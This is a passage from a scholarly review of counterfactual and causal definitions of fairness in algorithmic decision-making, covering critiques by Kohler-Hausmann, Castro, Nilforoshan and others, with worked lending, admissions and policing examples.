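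Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, doubts that "change the race and nothing else" describes a manipulation at all. Her objection would remain even if every manipulation were possible, so it differs from the older worry that nobody can actually change a person's race. That worry is not much of an obstacle, since researchers can estimate what smoking does even though they cannot order people to smoke for thirty years. Kohler-Hausmann also regards discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act, as "cruel" does. To detect it, we would need an account of the social meanings and practices that make up race, and a moral theory of how institutions should treat people given those meanings.

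### Causes and parts

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use religion to explain the objection. John is Catholic because his parents raised him as one. His upbringing is a cause of his religion, since it came first and is separate from it. John is also Catholic because he goes to Mass and accepts the Pope's authority, but these are part of what being Catholic is, not causes of it. Philosophers say that they constitute his being Catholic.

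Suppose a researcher draws an arrow in a causal graph from "Catholic" to "attends Mass" and asks what effect Catholicism has apart from Mass. This is easy to imagine for one person, since many Catholics skip Mass. But the graph is meant to describe how the category works in general. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead and stopped believing in the resurrection, their religion would be a different one, not Catholicism with two of its effects removed.

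A causal graph rules out this kind of connection by assuming modularity, which means that we can change each mechanism in the graph and leave the others as they were. In the Berkeley case there are two mechanisms:

department = f(sex) and admission = g(sex, department).

To find the direct effect of sex, we change it in the second equation and keep each applicant's department the same. This makes sense only if sex is separate from the pattern of applications, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny. They argue that two facts about our society, that people think of mathematics as male and that more men apply to study it, are part of what it means to be a man or a woman. If women and men applied to mathematics equally often, sex would mean something different, so we might learn little from an admissions committee's behaviour in that world about whether it discriminates in this one.

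They argue for including such patterns in the category with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it lacks what makes sex discrimination especially serious, because earlobes don't affect anyone's life elsewhere. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become more like sex discrimination. The patterns that a causal graph shows as effects of sex are therefore what make it wrong to act on sex.

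This explains well why the law protects sex and not earlobes, but it does not quite prove that the patterns are part of sex, because a reason for protecting something need not be part of it. A defender of causal graphs can say that sex is a bodily trait and that society's treatment of people with that trait is the reason to protect it.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which theory of race the counterfactuals require. Take the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." For people who doubt that races exist, there is no race to change. Constructivists hold that society created racial categories as part of a hierarchy, so they cannot separate Nora's race from her place in that hierarchy. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the remaining view, that race is a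 biological trait, as scientifically outdated. They add that whether the sentence is true depends on which imagined worlds we count as most similar to ours, and that people with different outlooks will choose differently.

They overlook two distinctions. They describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything about Nora the same except her race. An attribute-flip test does that, whereas counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it keeps only what her race does not affect. The list of theories also omits an intermediate position, which Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) call thin constructionism in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. On this view, society invented racial categories but sorts people into them by appearance and ancestry alone. Poverty and poor schooling can then be effects of race, even though race has no deep biological basis. The objection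 depends on thick constructionism, which treats social conditions such as schooling, housing and work as part of a person's race.

### What becomes of the four complaints

If the thick view is right, an applicant who says "if I had belonged to the other group and everything else had been the same" has not described a definite situation. If schooling and income are part of her race, holding them fixed means changing only some of what makes up her race.

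This objection damages some tests more than others. Suppose the exam applicant would have scored higher in the other group because its members went to better schools. Kusner and colleagues would let her schooling change along with her group, and so would someone who thinks schooling is part of the group. Both would calculate the same result, although the model still depends on the assumption that her ability is separate from her group.

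The problem is worse for tests that change the group while holding something else fixed, either a permitted variable or the underlying fact. To tell an unchanged-fact complaint from a changed-fact complaint, we have to ask whether the applicant would have known as much if she had belonged to the other group. If her knowledge comes largely from her schooling, and her schooling is part of her group membership, then imagining her in the other group with the same knowledge again changes her group membership only in part.

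This view does not affect every complaint. A student who blames her grade on her section of the course is still wrong, because being in section 2 only means having her name on a list. Complaints about past injustice can also avoid the problem if they are reworded. The exam applicant can say, "If the city had funded my school properly, I would have passed," which supposes a change to the city's budget but not to her race.

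### Changing what the decision-maker sees

Many social scientists avoid the problem by studying the perception of race. They imagine that the prosecutor who reads the file takes the arrested person to be white instead of Black, while the arrested person stays the same. Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments that vary the names on job applications as changing one aspect of race, which they call "race perception".

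Changing only the race that the decision-maker perceives is much easier to imagine, but it covers fewer complaints. It covers Ana's complaint about her prejudiced recruiter, but not that of the loan applicant whom prejudiced employers left without work, because the bank would see an unemployed applicant whatever race it took her to be.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that even perceptions of race cannot be varied alone. It imagines a society that believes in witches and recognises them by their pointed hats and warts. An anthropologist shows people there a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. If she has the hat and warts, they see a witch casting a spell with a wand. Otherwise they see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. Changing the hat and warts therefore also changes what the audience thinks she is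 doing, even though her movements stay the same.

A criminal record can work the same way. If police arrest Black people more readily, a prosecutor may find a clean record surprising in a Black defendant and ordinary in a white one. Telling the prosecutor that both defendants were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, makes the white defendant's presence there unexpected. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that making two people alike in one respect makes them different in another.

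Suppose police arrest Black offenders for one offence in five and white offenders for one in ten. On average, a Black man with two prior arrests has committed ten offences, and a white man with two prior arrests has committed twenty. A study that matches men by prior arrests therefore compares people with the same record but different conduct. If the prosecutor charges both at the same rate, whether that is equal treatment depends on whether the record or the conduct ought to count.

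A statistician could call this an interaction between race and record, and add a term for it to the model. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the word "interaction" because it suggests that the record has a meaning of its own, which race then modifies. They compare it to saying that the letter "e" interacts with "ffect" when someone reads "effect". But an interaction term may be enough to predict what the prosecutor will do. Neither an interaction term nor a better theory of perception can settle whether people with equal records deserve equal treatment.

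Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the point to a study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people at similar rates when their arrest charges and records were similar. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the finding shows an absence of discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat people with the same record alike. They accept the moral conclusions of much of the existing work and do not claim that testing for discrimination is impossible. They ask researchers to say what they take race to be and which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, a demand that is more modest than giving up the counterfactual model and harder to reject.

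### Race as shorthand for narrower changes

Kusner and colleagues also reply without relying on perception. They treat a change of race as a "notational shortcut" for a set of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For the loan applicant, the set might include a different name, a different school and an employer who was willing to hire her. Loftus and colleagues allow a reading that assumes even less, in which the counterfactual only compares two hypothetical people who have the same background variables but belong to different groups.

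The shorthand reply works well against the charge that the counterfactual has no meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is strongest when a whole category changes, as when all Catholics give up Mass. But a complaint usually concerns one person, and the category survives a change in one person, just as Catholicism survives if John skips Mass. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that researchers care about individuals only for what they reveal about general patterns. That may be true of researchers, but a woman refused a loan wants to know about her own case.

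The shorthand still has to stand for a particular list of changes, however. The exam applicant would pass if the list included her school, and fail if it included only her name. Kusner and colleagues give no rule for deciding what belongs on it.

Mossé and colleagues offer a more exact version of the same idea. They state the critics' argument as follows:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes her worse treatment.
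2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is a social construction, so its effects are not modular.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

They reply that the argument wrongly assumes that race and its parts must appear in the same model. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. We can say that it pecked because the object was red, or because it was crimson. An object can't change from red to blue and keep its exact shade, but that is no reason to doubt that redness makes the bird peck. We only need one model for broad colours, another for exact shades, and a rule that says which shades count as red. Race would be like red, and names, ancestry and schooling would be like the shades.

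The comparison works because the bird treats all reds alike, so replacing crimson with cyan has the same effect as replacing scarlet with turquoise. Employers may not respond so uniformly to different signs of race. Mossé and colleagues note that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé could have a different effect from changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. If the first change lowered the chance of an interview by 4 percentage points and the second by 12, there would be no single figure for the effect of race without a decision about how to weight the two. Mossé and colleagues accept this, and think it is largely an empirical question whether the parts of race behave similarly enough for race to count as a cause.

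They also distinguish what belongs to a category from what a test should hold fixed. A study could send a man and a woman to job interviews, both in skirts. Their clothes would be the same, but the study would compare a woman who follows the norms of dress with a man who breaks them. A researcher who thinks dress is part of gender could still choose this comparison to study how employers treat men who break the norms. The choice needs a moral reason, namely that the two applicants deserve the same treatment.

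Mossé and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "because of her race." They call it attribute discrimination when she would have fared better as a member of another race, and norm discrimination when she would have fared better if race itself had been different, for instance if it had not brought poverty with it. The exam applicant who complains about her school's funding is close to claiming norm discrimination, which doesn't require her to imagine herself as a member of another group.

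### One prosecutor, several effects of race

In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) challenges an assumption shared by the critics and many of the researchers they criticise, that an effect of race must be defined with everything else held equal. He argues that a person's race depends on descent, real or presumed, so a white man arrested in Brownsville is still white, though he may be unusual there. Researchers can therefore pair either race with any neighbourhood or record, and choose whether those features stay the same or vary with race.

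Suppose a prosecutor ignores race but charges more of the people arrested in a poor neighbourhood, where police arrest most of the Black defendants and few of the white ones.

| | Black arrestees | White arrestees |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested in the poor neighbourhood | 80% | 20% |
| Charged, if arrested there | 70% | 70% |
| Charged, if arrested elsewhere | 50% | 50% |
| Charged overall | 66% | 54% |

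Race has no effect if we hold the neighbourhood fixed, but an effect of 12 percentage points if we let the neighbourhood vary as it does in each group. Leavitt calls the first the all-else-equal effect and the second the within-race effect. Other effects lie in between and hold only some features fixed. He counts all of them as genuine effects because each compares how the same prosecutor would respond to two different files.

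The choice can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. He found no detectable preference with all else equal, but a clear preference in the same data when the candidates' other traits varied with their ethnicity.

Leavitt argues convincingly against the critics that a thick view of race does not rule out causal effects. But his effects describe a decision-maker who could meet either of two people. They do not establish what would have happened to the man in the first file if he had been white. The man's complaint becomes a comparison with somebody else, much like one with a legal comparator. Someone must also decide which effect matters, and in the prosecutor's case this is the old question of whether to permit the use of neighbourhood. *Causal Humility* (2026) warns that institutions may give a causal model more authority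 than the evidence supports, since researchers can define social categories in several ways and the data may fit more than one account. A prosecutor's office that published only the zero from the table would be making this mistake.

### Keeping the group and changing the background

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid changing anyone's race by using backtracking counterfactuals. Loftus also helped develop counterfactual fairness. A backtracking counterfactual starts from a different decision and works back to the background conditions that could have produced it, rather than changing the group and computing a new decision. This leaves every equation in the model as it is, so the method does not need modularity.

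In their main example, a company makes an offer to anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority. Suppose half of the applicants belong to each group and half of each group are qualified.

| Applicant | Result |
|---|---|
| Minority, unqualified | Refused |
| Minority, qualified | Offer |
| Majority, unqualified | Offer |
| Majority, qualified | Offer |

Ines belongs to the minority, is unqualified and gets no offer. An ordinary counterfactual moves her to the majority, where she gets one with the same qualifications, so she has an unchanged-fact complaint. The backtracking calculation goes differently:

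1. Keep Ines in the minority, and treat her qualifications as something that could have been different.
2. Suppose that she received an offer.
3. Ask which qualifications could explain it. Only being qualified could, so the probability that she is qualified in the imagined case is 100 percent.

For a member of the majority, the same calculation gives 50 percent, because an offer reveals nothing about that person's qualifications. Among everyone who would receive an offer, two in three are qualified. Bynum and colleagues say that individuals have equal opportunity when their own figure matches the one for the whole population. Ines's figure does not match, so the rule does not give her equal opportunity. The calculation therefore detects the discrimination of requiring qualifications from her but not from majority applicants.

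Someone must first choose the "opportunity set", the features in which people's opportunities ought to be equal. The choice affected the results when Bynum and colleagues tested four predictors on the law school data. With the entrance exam score in the set, all four failed, including the one that satisfies Kusner and colleagues' criterion. Bynum and colleagues say that a designer who finds an imbalance in some qualification morally acceptable can leave that qualification out of the set, which amounts to treating it as a permitted variable.

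Suppose the company now hires every qualified applicant and no one else, but unequal schools mean that 30 percent of the minority and 70 percent of the majority are qualified. The rule passes when the groups are compared, because in both groups everyone who gets an offer is qualified and everyone who is refused is not. A lottery fails, because 30 percent of the minority winners would be qualified, compared with 70 percent of the majority winners. Bynum and colleagues also found in their simulations that a random predictor fails when a qualification is unevenly spread. They conclude that fairness would then require changing whatever produced the imbalance.

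The drawback of the method is that Ines can no longer say "If I had belonged to the majority, I would have had an offer", only that her group must meet a condition that the other group need not meet. Under the rule that hires only qualified people, a minority applicant cannot say that she would have gone to a better school and qualified if she had been in the majority. She can make this complaint about past injustice only if the designer adds school funding to the opportunity set.

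The method also cannot distinguish a true complaint about the group from a false one. In the simulations, Bynum and colleagues linked people's circumstances to their age group, and they note that the results do not depend on whether the link is causal. A county where Muslims happen to be younger could therefore look the same as one where discrimination has made them poorer. The two counties differ in whether changing a defendant's religion would change anything else about him, which the method cannot determine.

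## The view that fairness depends on consequences and background justice

Every criterion so far concerns how someone's group affects a decision. Some critics think these criteria leave out much of what makes a decision fair. A classifier might pass a counterfactual test and still serve an unjust purpose or burden people who are already badly off. Requiring every classifier to pass such a test could even harm the groups it was meant to protect.

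### A tool that flags only Black defendants

Castro imagines a pretrial tool called SUNDIAL, which labels defendants high risk if they know some law and are mischievous. He stipulates that race affects neither trait. But because the police patrol only some schools, they never arrest a white person who knows law. Everyone SUNDIAL labels high risk is therefore Black, including some innocent people. The court could have chosen another tool, RADAR, which ignores legal knowledge and looks for a kind of mischievousness that is equally common among its Black and white defendants. Castro concludes that SUNDIAL is counterfactually fair but that using it is unfair.

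Whether SUNDIAL passes depends on where the test begins. Suppose it labels an innocent Black defendant high risk. If he had been white, he would have had the same two traits, and SUNDIAL would have given him the same label if it had assessed him. But it would presumably never have assessed him, because the police would not have arrested him. His complaint that he would have avoided the label if he were white is therefore false if we test the tool alone, but true if we test it together with the policing. In the second case it is an unchanged-fact complaint, because he is innocent in both worlds. The example shows that testing only one part of a system can miss this kind of unfairness, but it does not show that counterfactual tests must miss it.

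Now suppose an auditor has only the court's records. The police have arrested 50 innocent, mischievous Black people, 20 of whom know law, and 30 similar white people, none of whom do. Race predicts legal knowledge in these records but doesn't cause it. The usual causal models assume that people's background variables are unrelated to their group. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) prove that a predictor can be counterfactually fair under such a model only if its predictions have the same distribution in each group. SUNDIAL flags 40 percent of these Black defendants and none of the white ones, so it would fail under any such model that fitted the records, and the auditor would wrongly blame race for the difference in legal knowledge.

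Fawkes and colleagues raise the same doubt about the law school data. Some men who applied to law school might never have taken the entrance exam if they had been born female, so the women who applied are a poor guide to what those men would have been like as women. Their formal results on selection cover sex at birth, which is close to random in the whole population. Race is not close to random, because it is related to family wealth and neighbourhood from birth, so the difficulty is at least as serious for race.

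Castro's objection to SUNDIAL also does not require imagining a change of race. If RADAR predicts about as well, the court has little excuse for choosing SUNDIAL, whose mistakes all fall on Black defendants.

### An impartial rule with an unjust aim

Castro distinguishes a classification rule, such as "label people with these traits high risk", from the ultimate rule it is meant to carry out, such as "label those who would be rearrested". He thinks that error rates, calibration and counterfactual fairness all fail as measures of fairness because they test whether a classifier applies its ultimate rule impartially, which he calls formal fairness, but not whether anyone should be following that rule. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, detaining everyone who would be rearrested is unfair even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

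This diagnosis fits calibration better than counterfactual fairness. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly in that town would fail the counterfactual test, because race affects rearrest there. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires more than impartial application. Castro is right, though, that it does not assess the aim, since a prison that chose inmates for solitary confinement by lottery would pass the test.

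*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) gives a more realistic example. An employer wants to hire people who will serve as many customers as possible, which depends on the quality of their work and their hours. Parental leave reduces those hours, so the employer uses age and sex to predict which applicants will take it. Suppose parental leave is the protected attribute. Because the leave comes after the application, changing whether an applicant will take it changes nothing the employer sees, and the hiring policy passes the test. Yet the employer is rejecting people because it expects them to take leave. If age and sex were also protected, this policy would fail, but a policy that predicted leave from other information would still pass.

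Jørgensen and colleagues propose to test the employer's aim instead of its policy. They imagine an employer that already knows how good each applicant's work will be, and ask whether it would gain anything by also learning who will take leave. An employer that wants to maximise the number of customers served would gain, so its aim is unfair, while one that cares only about the quality of the work would not. The test identifies an unfair aim however the employer makes its guesses. But someone must still decide which qualities an employer is entitled to care about, and a small shop could reasonably say that hours matter too.

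Whether a classifier is fair also depends on what happens to the people it flags. Castro describes a tool that predicts violence and wrongly flags more men than women, because men are violent more often. If the people it flags receive vouchers for free anger management counselling, the men who don't need it can decline, and nobody seems to have been wronged. The same mistakes would be much harder to accept if a court jailed everyone the tool flagged.

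### Disadvantages that do not follow group lines

A decision can also be unfair to someone for reasons unrelated to any protected group. Suppose a law school tries to satisfy counterfactual fairness by admitting applicants who have passed a pre-law course. Its applicants come from two local colleges with the same racial mix. One college started offering the course while these students were there, and the other never did. The admissions rule passes because race and sex have no effect on who could take the course, even though the students at the second college never had a chance to qualify.

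Defenders of the criterion can reply that it is meant to detect discrimination against groups, and that this case involves a different kind of unfairness. They could also add the applicant's college to the list of protected attributes, but they would have to do the same for every other arbitrary obstacle they could think of.

Luck egalitarians would go further. They hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own, which suggests protecting every characteristic that people did not choose. Even that would not always give the result they want. Suppose a bank insures business loans and decides whom to insure by predicting how good each owner's future decisions will be. Frank and Rita inherited neighbouring businesses and have no other way to make a living. Frank has a long history of reckless decisions but is not about to make another, while Rita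 has always been careful but is about to make one bad mistake. The bank predicts both correctly, insures Frank and turns Rita down. Rita then defaults because of her mistake, and Frank defaults because his shop is destroyed by a meteorite that could as easily have hit hers.

The bank looked only at choices, for which people are responsible, so its decision passes the counterfactual fairness test. But Rita ends up worse off than Frank, although she has chosen far more responsibly over her life. On the usual luck-egalitarian view this is unfair, because a person's whole record of choices matters, not just the choice that caused the loss. Some luck egalitarians judge each event separately and could accept the result. The case is a good reason not to treat counterfactual fairness as a full theory of who should end up with what. It is a weaker objection to using the criterion to guard against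 discrimination, since neither Frank nor Rita is discriminated against.

### When passing leaves everyone worse off

Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that requiring decisions to pass causal tests can harm the very groups the tests are meant to protect. They divide the tests into two families. One family considers what would happen if the decision were different, and the other considers what would happen if the person's group were different. For a college choosing students, the definitions require the following:

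| What changes | Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share of each race would have graduated if admitted |
| The decision | Counterfactual equalized odds | Among those who would graduate if admitted, each race has the same admission rate, and likewise among those who would not |
| The decision | Conditional principal fairness | Each race has the same admission rate among applicants who share certain features and whose graduation depends on admission in the same way |
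| The group | Counterfactual fairness | Changing applicants' race, with all its effects, leaves their chance of admission the same |
| The group | Path-specific fairness | Changing their race along the unfair routes only leaves their chance the same |

*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) introduced principal fairness, the idea that nobody should discriminate among people whom a decision would affect in similar ways.

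To judge the results, Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine people who all want the college to produce more graduates but who differ in how much they value diversity, with some not valuing it at all. An admissions policy is Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another that at least one of these people would like more and none would like less. It is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt one that all of them would like more.

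Suppose a college has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In group 0, 60 applicants are well prepared and 40 are poorly prepared. In group 1, the numbers are reversed because its members went to worse schools. Well-prepared students have an 80 percent chance of graduating, and poorly prepared students have a 40 percent chance.

| Policy | Admitted from group 0 | Admitted from group 1 | Expected graduates |
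|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Best prepared only | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 45 best from group 0, 55 best from group 1 | 45 | 55 | 74 |

The third policy produces more graduates than the lottery and admits more students from the disadvantaged group. Everyone who values graduation prefers it to the lottery, however much they care about diversity, so it strongly Pareto dominates the lottery. The second policy produces even more graduates but less diversity, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is better than the third.

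The lottery is in the table because counterfactual fairness can require it. Suppose the college sees only each applicant's group and preparation, and that anyone might have been either well or poorly prepared in the other group. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Say that they are the well-prepared members of group 0.
2. If they had belonged to group 1, some would have been well prepared and others poorly prepared. Their average chance must stay the same, so both kinds of applicant in group 1 must also have the highest chance.
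3. If the poorly prepared members of group 0 had belonged to group 1, they would all have had that highest chance. They must therefore have it already.

Every applicant has the same chance of admission, whatever their preparation. If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could choose by age, but still not by preparation.

Nilforoshan and colleagues obtained the same result in a simulation of 100,000 applicants. One racial group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered its members' preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test scores. Among the policies that satisfied each definition, the researchers found the one that best combined graduation and diversity. In every case another policy produced both more graduates and more diversity. Counterfactual fairness led to a lottery, and so did path-specific fairness when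 the unfair route ran from race through educational opportunities to test scores.

They also prove that policies satisfying most of these definitions are strongly Pareto dominated for "almost every" distribution of applicants, meaning that a distribution picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. This is because everyone in the imagined set wants the strongest applicants within each group, so an efficient policy needs a cutoff for each group. Those cutoffs would also satisfy the fairness definition only by an exact coincidence. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding and can be compatible with an efficient policy, though not in some common cases where the disadvantaged group has a lower graduation rate.

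The theorem does not establish how large the loss is, and a policy counts as dominated even if the college loses only one graduate in a thousand years. The result also assumes that the number of places is fixed, that applicants' prospects vary smoothly instead of bunching at a few values, and that everyone ranks the applicants within a group in the same way.

### How defenders can respond

The college can avoid a lottery if group membership changes every applicant's score by the same amount. If belonging to group 0 lowered every score by exactly ten points, for example, the college could set group 0's cutoff ten points lower and still admit the best applicants. The Fair Add predictor in the law school study avoided a lottery by assuming that race shifted scores by a fixed amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, since race probably affects different people's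 scores differently. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that the lottery requirement is a real problem. In one of their examples, the random part of a student's grade would have been different in the other group. Counterfactual fairness then requires a lottery, although correcting the grades for prejudice and admitting the best students seems fair.

Silva, answering other critics, separates predictions from decisions. He says counterfactual fairness was designed to constrain a prediction about one person, and that a college can then take other aims into account, such as a minimum intake from some background. This would let the college pursue diversity, but it doesn't solve the lottery problem. The three-step argument applies equally to a prediction based on group and preparation, so that prediction would have to be the same for everyone.

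A deeper reply is that the imagined critics care only about graduation and diversity, so they don't include anyone who thinks applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes people who value a fairness constraint for its own sake from those who use it as a rough guide to good outcomes, and finds both positions defensible in principle. Pareto dominance is a strong argument against using the constraint as a guide. People who value it for its own sake can accept the whole proof and answer that fairness sometimes requires worse outcomes, though a lottery that gives fewer places to the disadvantaged group is an odd thing to accept for the sake of fairness.

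The policy that beats the lottery in the example also creates complaints, because it turns away 15 well-prepared applicants from group 0 while admitting 15 poorly prepared ones from group 1. Each of the 15 rejected applicants can truthfully say that the college would have admitted her with the same preparation if she had belonged to group 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues would weigh this against the extra graduates and diversity, but their calculation does not represent her complaint.

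Which policies count as efficient also depends on what we value. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, treat fairness between groups as a goal alongside the decision-maker's own. They too find that the best rules set separate cutoffs for each group. But with some measures of fairness, the best rule chooses people below a cutoff and passes over those with better prospects. Few of the applicants passed over would call that fair, so a measure of group fairness can go wrong even when it is one of the goals.

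### Adding to an earlier injustice

Consequences also matter when a decision-maker relies on a fact that injustice produced. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) explains Hellman's view that acting on such evidence compounds the original injustice, even if the evidence is accurate. A court can do this by treating poverty as evidence of guilt, and an insurer can do it by charging people more because their city has neglected their roads.

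Loi and colleagues, the same three philosophers who proposed causal equal protection, think Hellman's idea condemns too much. They compare two systems for directing police patrols. One uses records of past crime to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find crimes in progress. Segregation and lack of investment have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems send more police there, and innocent residents face more stops and searches. Both systems therefore compound an earlier injustice, yet the cameras seem less unfair.

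Loi and colleagues explain the difference with a counterfactual about injustice instead of race. They ask whether a piece of evidence would still be evidence in a similar world without the injustice. To find out, they identify the mechanism that makes it evidence, check whether that mechanism is part of the injustice, and then imagine removing it.

| Evidence | What it indicates | Still evidence without the injustice? |
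|---|---|---|
| Past crime in a segregated neighbourhood | More crime there | Probably not |
| Past crime at a busy station | More crime there | Yes, because crowds attract thieves |
| Camera footage | A crime in progress | Yes |
| Diabetes | A drug will work less well | Yes, if the reason is biological |
| Unstable housing | A treatment will fail because the patient misses appointments | No |

When evidence fails this test, they urge more caution about using it to punish or burden people, though the same evidence can be an extra reason to help them. A hospital that predicts missed appointments could provide transport instead of refusing treatment, and a city that predicts crime could install better street lighting instead of sending more patrols. A counterfactual fairness test would treat the helpful and harmful uses alike, because race affects the prediction in both.

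The method avoids changing someone's race while keeping everything else the same, but imagining a city that never had segregation is hardly easier. Loi and colleagues answer that we only need reasonable confidence about particular mechanisms. We can be fairly sure that cameras would still record crimes in a just city, but less sure about prior convictions. Loi and colleagues suggest that past offending might no longer predict future offending in a just society. However, some people might still reoffend there for reasons unrelated to injustice.

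The test also does not help people whose disadvantage is relevant to the decision. If a patient has diabetes because of injustice and the drug works less well for diabetics, a hospital with few doses may take that into account. Loi and colleagues think the remedy must come earlier, through better food, cleaner surroundings and preventive care, because the hospital cannot make the drug work better by allocating it differently. This is the strongest case for leaving the remedy to social policy. The patient who misses appointments is different, because the hospital itself can remove the obstacle. If it could pay her bus fare but refuses to treat her, it is partly responsible for the result.

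### What the critics would ask instead

In the earlier case of the loan applicant whom prejudiced employers have left without work, Castro would ask whether the bank's lending rule puts unjustified burdens on people who are already worse off or helps sustain an oppressive practice, rather than whether her group affected the decision. The rule may well do both. Hellman would ask whether refusing the loan adds to the wrong the employers did her, and it does.

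Loi and colleagues would ask whether unemployment would still predict default if no employer were prejudiced. It presumably would, because people without wages struggle to repay loans in any society. So on their principle, the bank needs no special caution about using her unemployment, even though injustice caused it. In this case their view is much closer to the bank's than to Hellman's, although they and Hellman both start from concern about past injustice.

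Nilforoshan and colleagues would compare the likely results of different lending policies, including who gets credit and who ends up in debt. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, defend this approach as a basis for criticising fairness definitions, but admit that it may not offer a practical way to choose. Someone must decide whose interests count, how to add them up and how much weight to give the distant future. A bank can estimate next year's defaults from its records, but it has much less evidence about whether lending to more people like her would weaken employers' prejudice over the next twenty years.

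## Whether data can show which complaint a person has

In the earlier lending example, the bank lends to people with jobs and to nobody else. An applicant without a job says she would have had one if she had been in the other group, and so would have got the loan. Everyone can read the bank's rule, so the only open question is what her file would have contained. All the causal views need an answer to that question, but the bank's records show each applicant in only one group.

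### Two models that fit the same records

Let A be an applicant's group and U a background variable. Each is 0 or 1, like the toss of a fair coin, and neither affects the other. Let X be 1 if she has a job and 0 if she does not, so the bank's decision equals X. Here are two models of how people get jobs:

- No-effect model: X = U. Some local employers hire everyone, and the others hire nobody.
- Reversal model: X = U XOR A, which is 1 when U and A differ and 0 when they match. Some local employers hire only members of group 0, and the others hire only members of group 1.

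| Group (A) | Background (U) | Job in the no-effect model | Job in the reversal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

In both models, half of each group have jobs, so records of A and X look the same however many applicants they cover. Even an experiment that assigned babies to groups at random could not distinguish the models, because half of each group would still grow up to have jobs. Yet changing A alters nobody's result in the no-effect model and everybody's in the reversal model, so every refused applicant's complaint is false if the first model is right and true if the second is. A mixture of the models would also fit the data, so the share of true complaints could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

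The most direct remedy is to record U. In the example of the bank with two loan officers, the averages concealed the same pattern, but an auditor who knew which officer had handled each file would have seen it. Usually, though, U stands for everything the records leave out, and nobody can list all of that. Criteria that compare averages, such as causal equal protection, avoid the problem only because they don't distinguish between the two models.

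Silva gives an example with scores instead of coins. Suppose that belonging to a group adds a fixed amount to a person's score. If she had belonged to the other group, the rest of her score might have stayed the same, or she might have drawn a different value for it. These possibilities imply different counterfactuals, but no experiment can tell them apart. For this reason, Kusner and colleagues advised treating any causal model as provisional.

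### How far the records narrow the answer

Records are more informative when outcomes differ between the groups. Suppose that half of group 0 and 70 percent of group 1 have jobs, and that no hidden cause links group to employment. Then at least 20 in every 100 members of group 0 would gain a job by changing groups, because otherwise group 1 could not be 20 points ahead. They are all among the 50 who have no job, so at least 40 percent of the refused applicants in group 0 have a true complaint. The share could be as high as 100 percent if enough of its members with jobs would lose them by changing groups.

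| Group 0 with jobs | Group 1 with jobs | True complaints among refused members of group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| 50% | 70% | 40 to 100% |
| 30% | 90% | 86 to 100% |

An extra assumption can turn a range into a single number. If nobody would lose a job by moving to group 1, exactly 40 percent of the complaints in the middle row are true. Silva similarly assumes, when he discusses the disabled law school applicant, that nobody would get worse grades without the disability. A stronger assumption, that group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount, can settle individual cases, as it did for the exam applicant. But the records cannot confirm either assumption.

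*PC-Fairness*, by Yongkai Wu and colleagues, calculates such ranges for more complicated graphs. The method sorts people into types according to how they would respond to each combination of causes. It then finds the smallest and largest effect that group membership could have across all mixtures of types that would reproduce the records. The decision is fair if the whole range lies within a chosen tolerance, and unfair if the whole range lies beyond it. If only part of the range lies within the tolerance, the data cannot show whether the decision is fair.

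Wu and colleagues applied the method to census records of people's incomes, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Their ranges showed unfairness in four of the eight sets of people they compared and fairness in one, and left the other three undecided. In the clearest case, group membership changed the chance of the prediction by 44 to 53 points.

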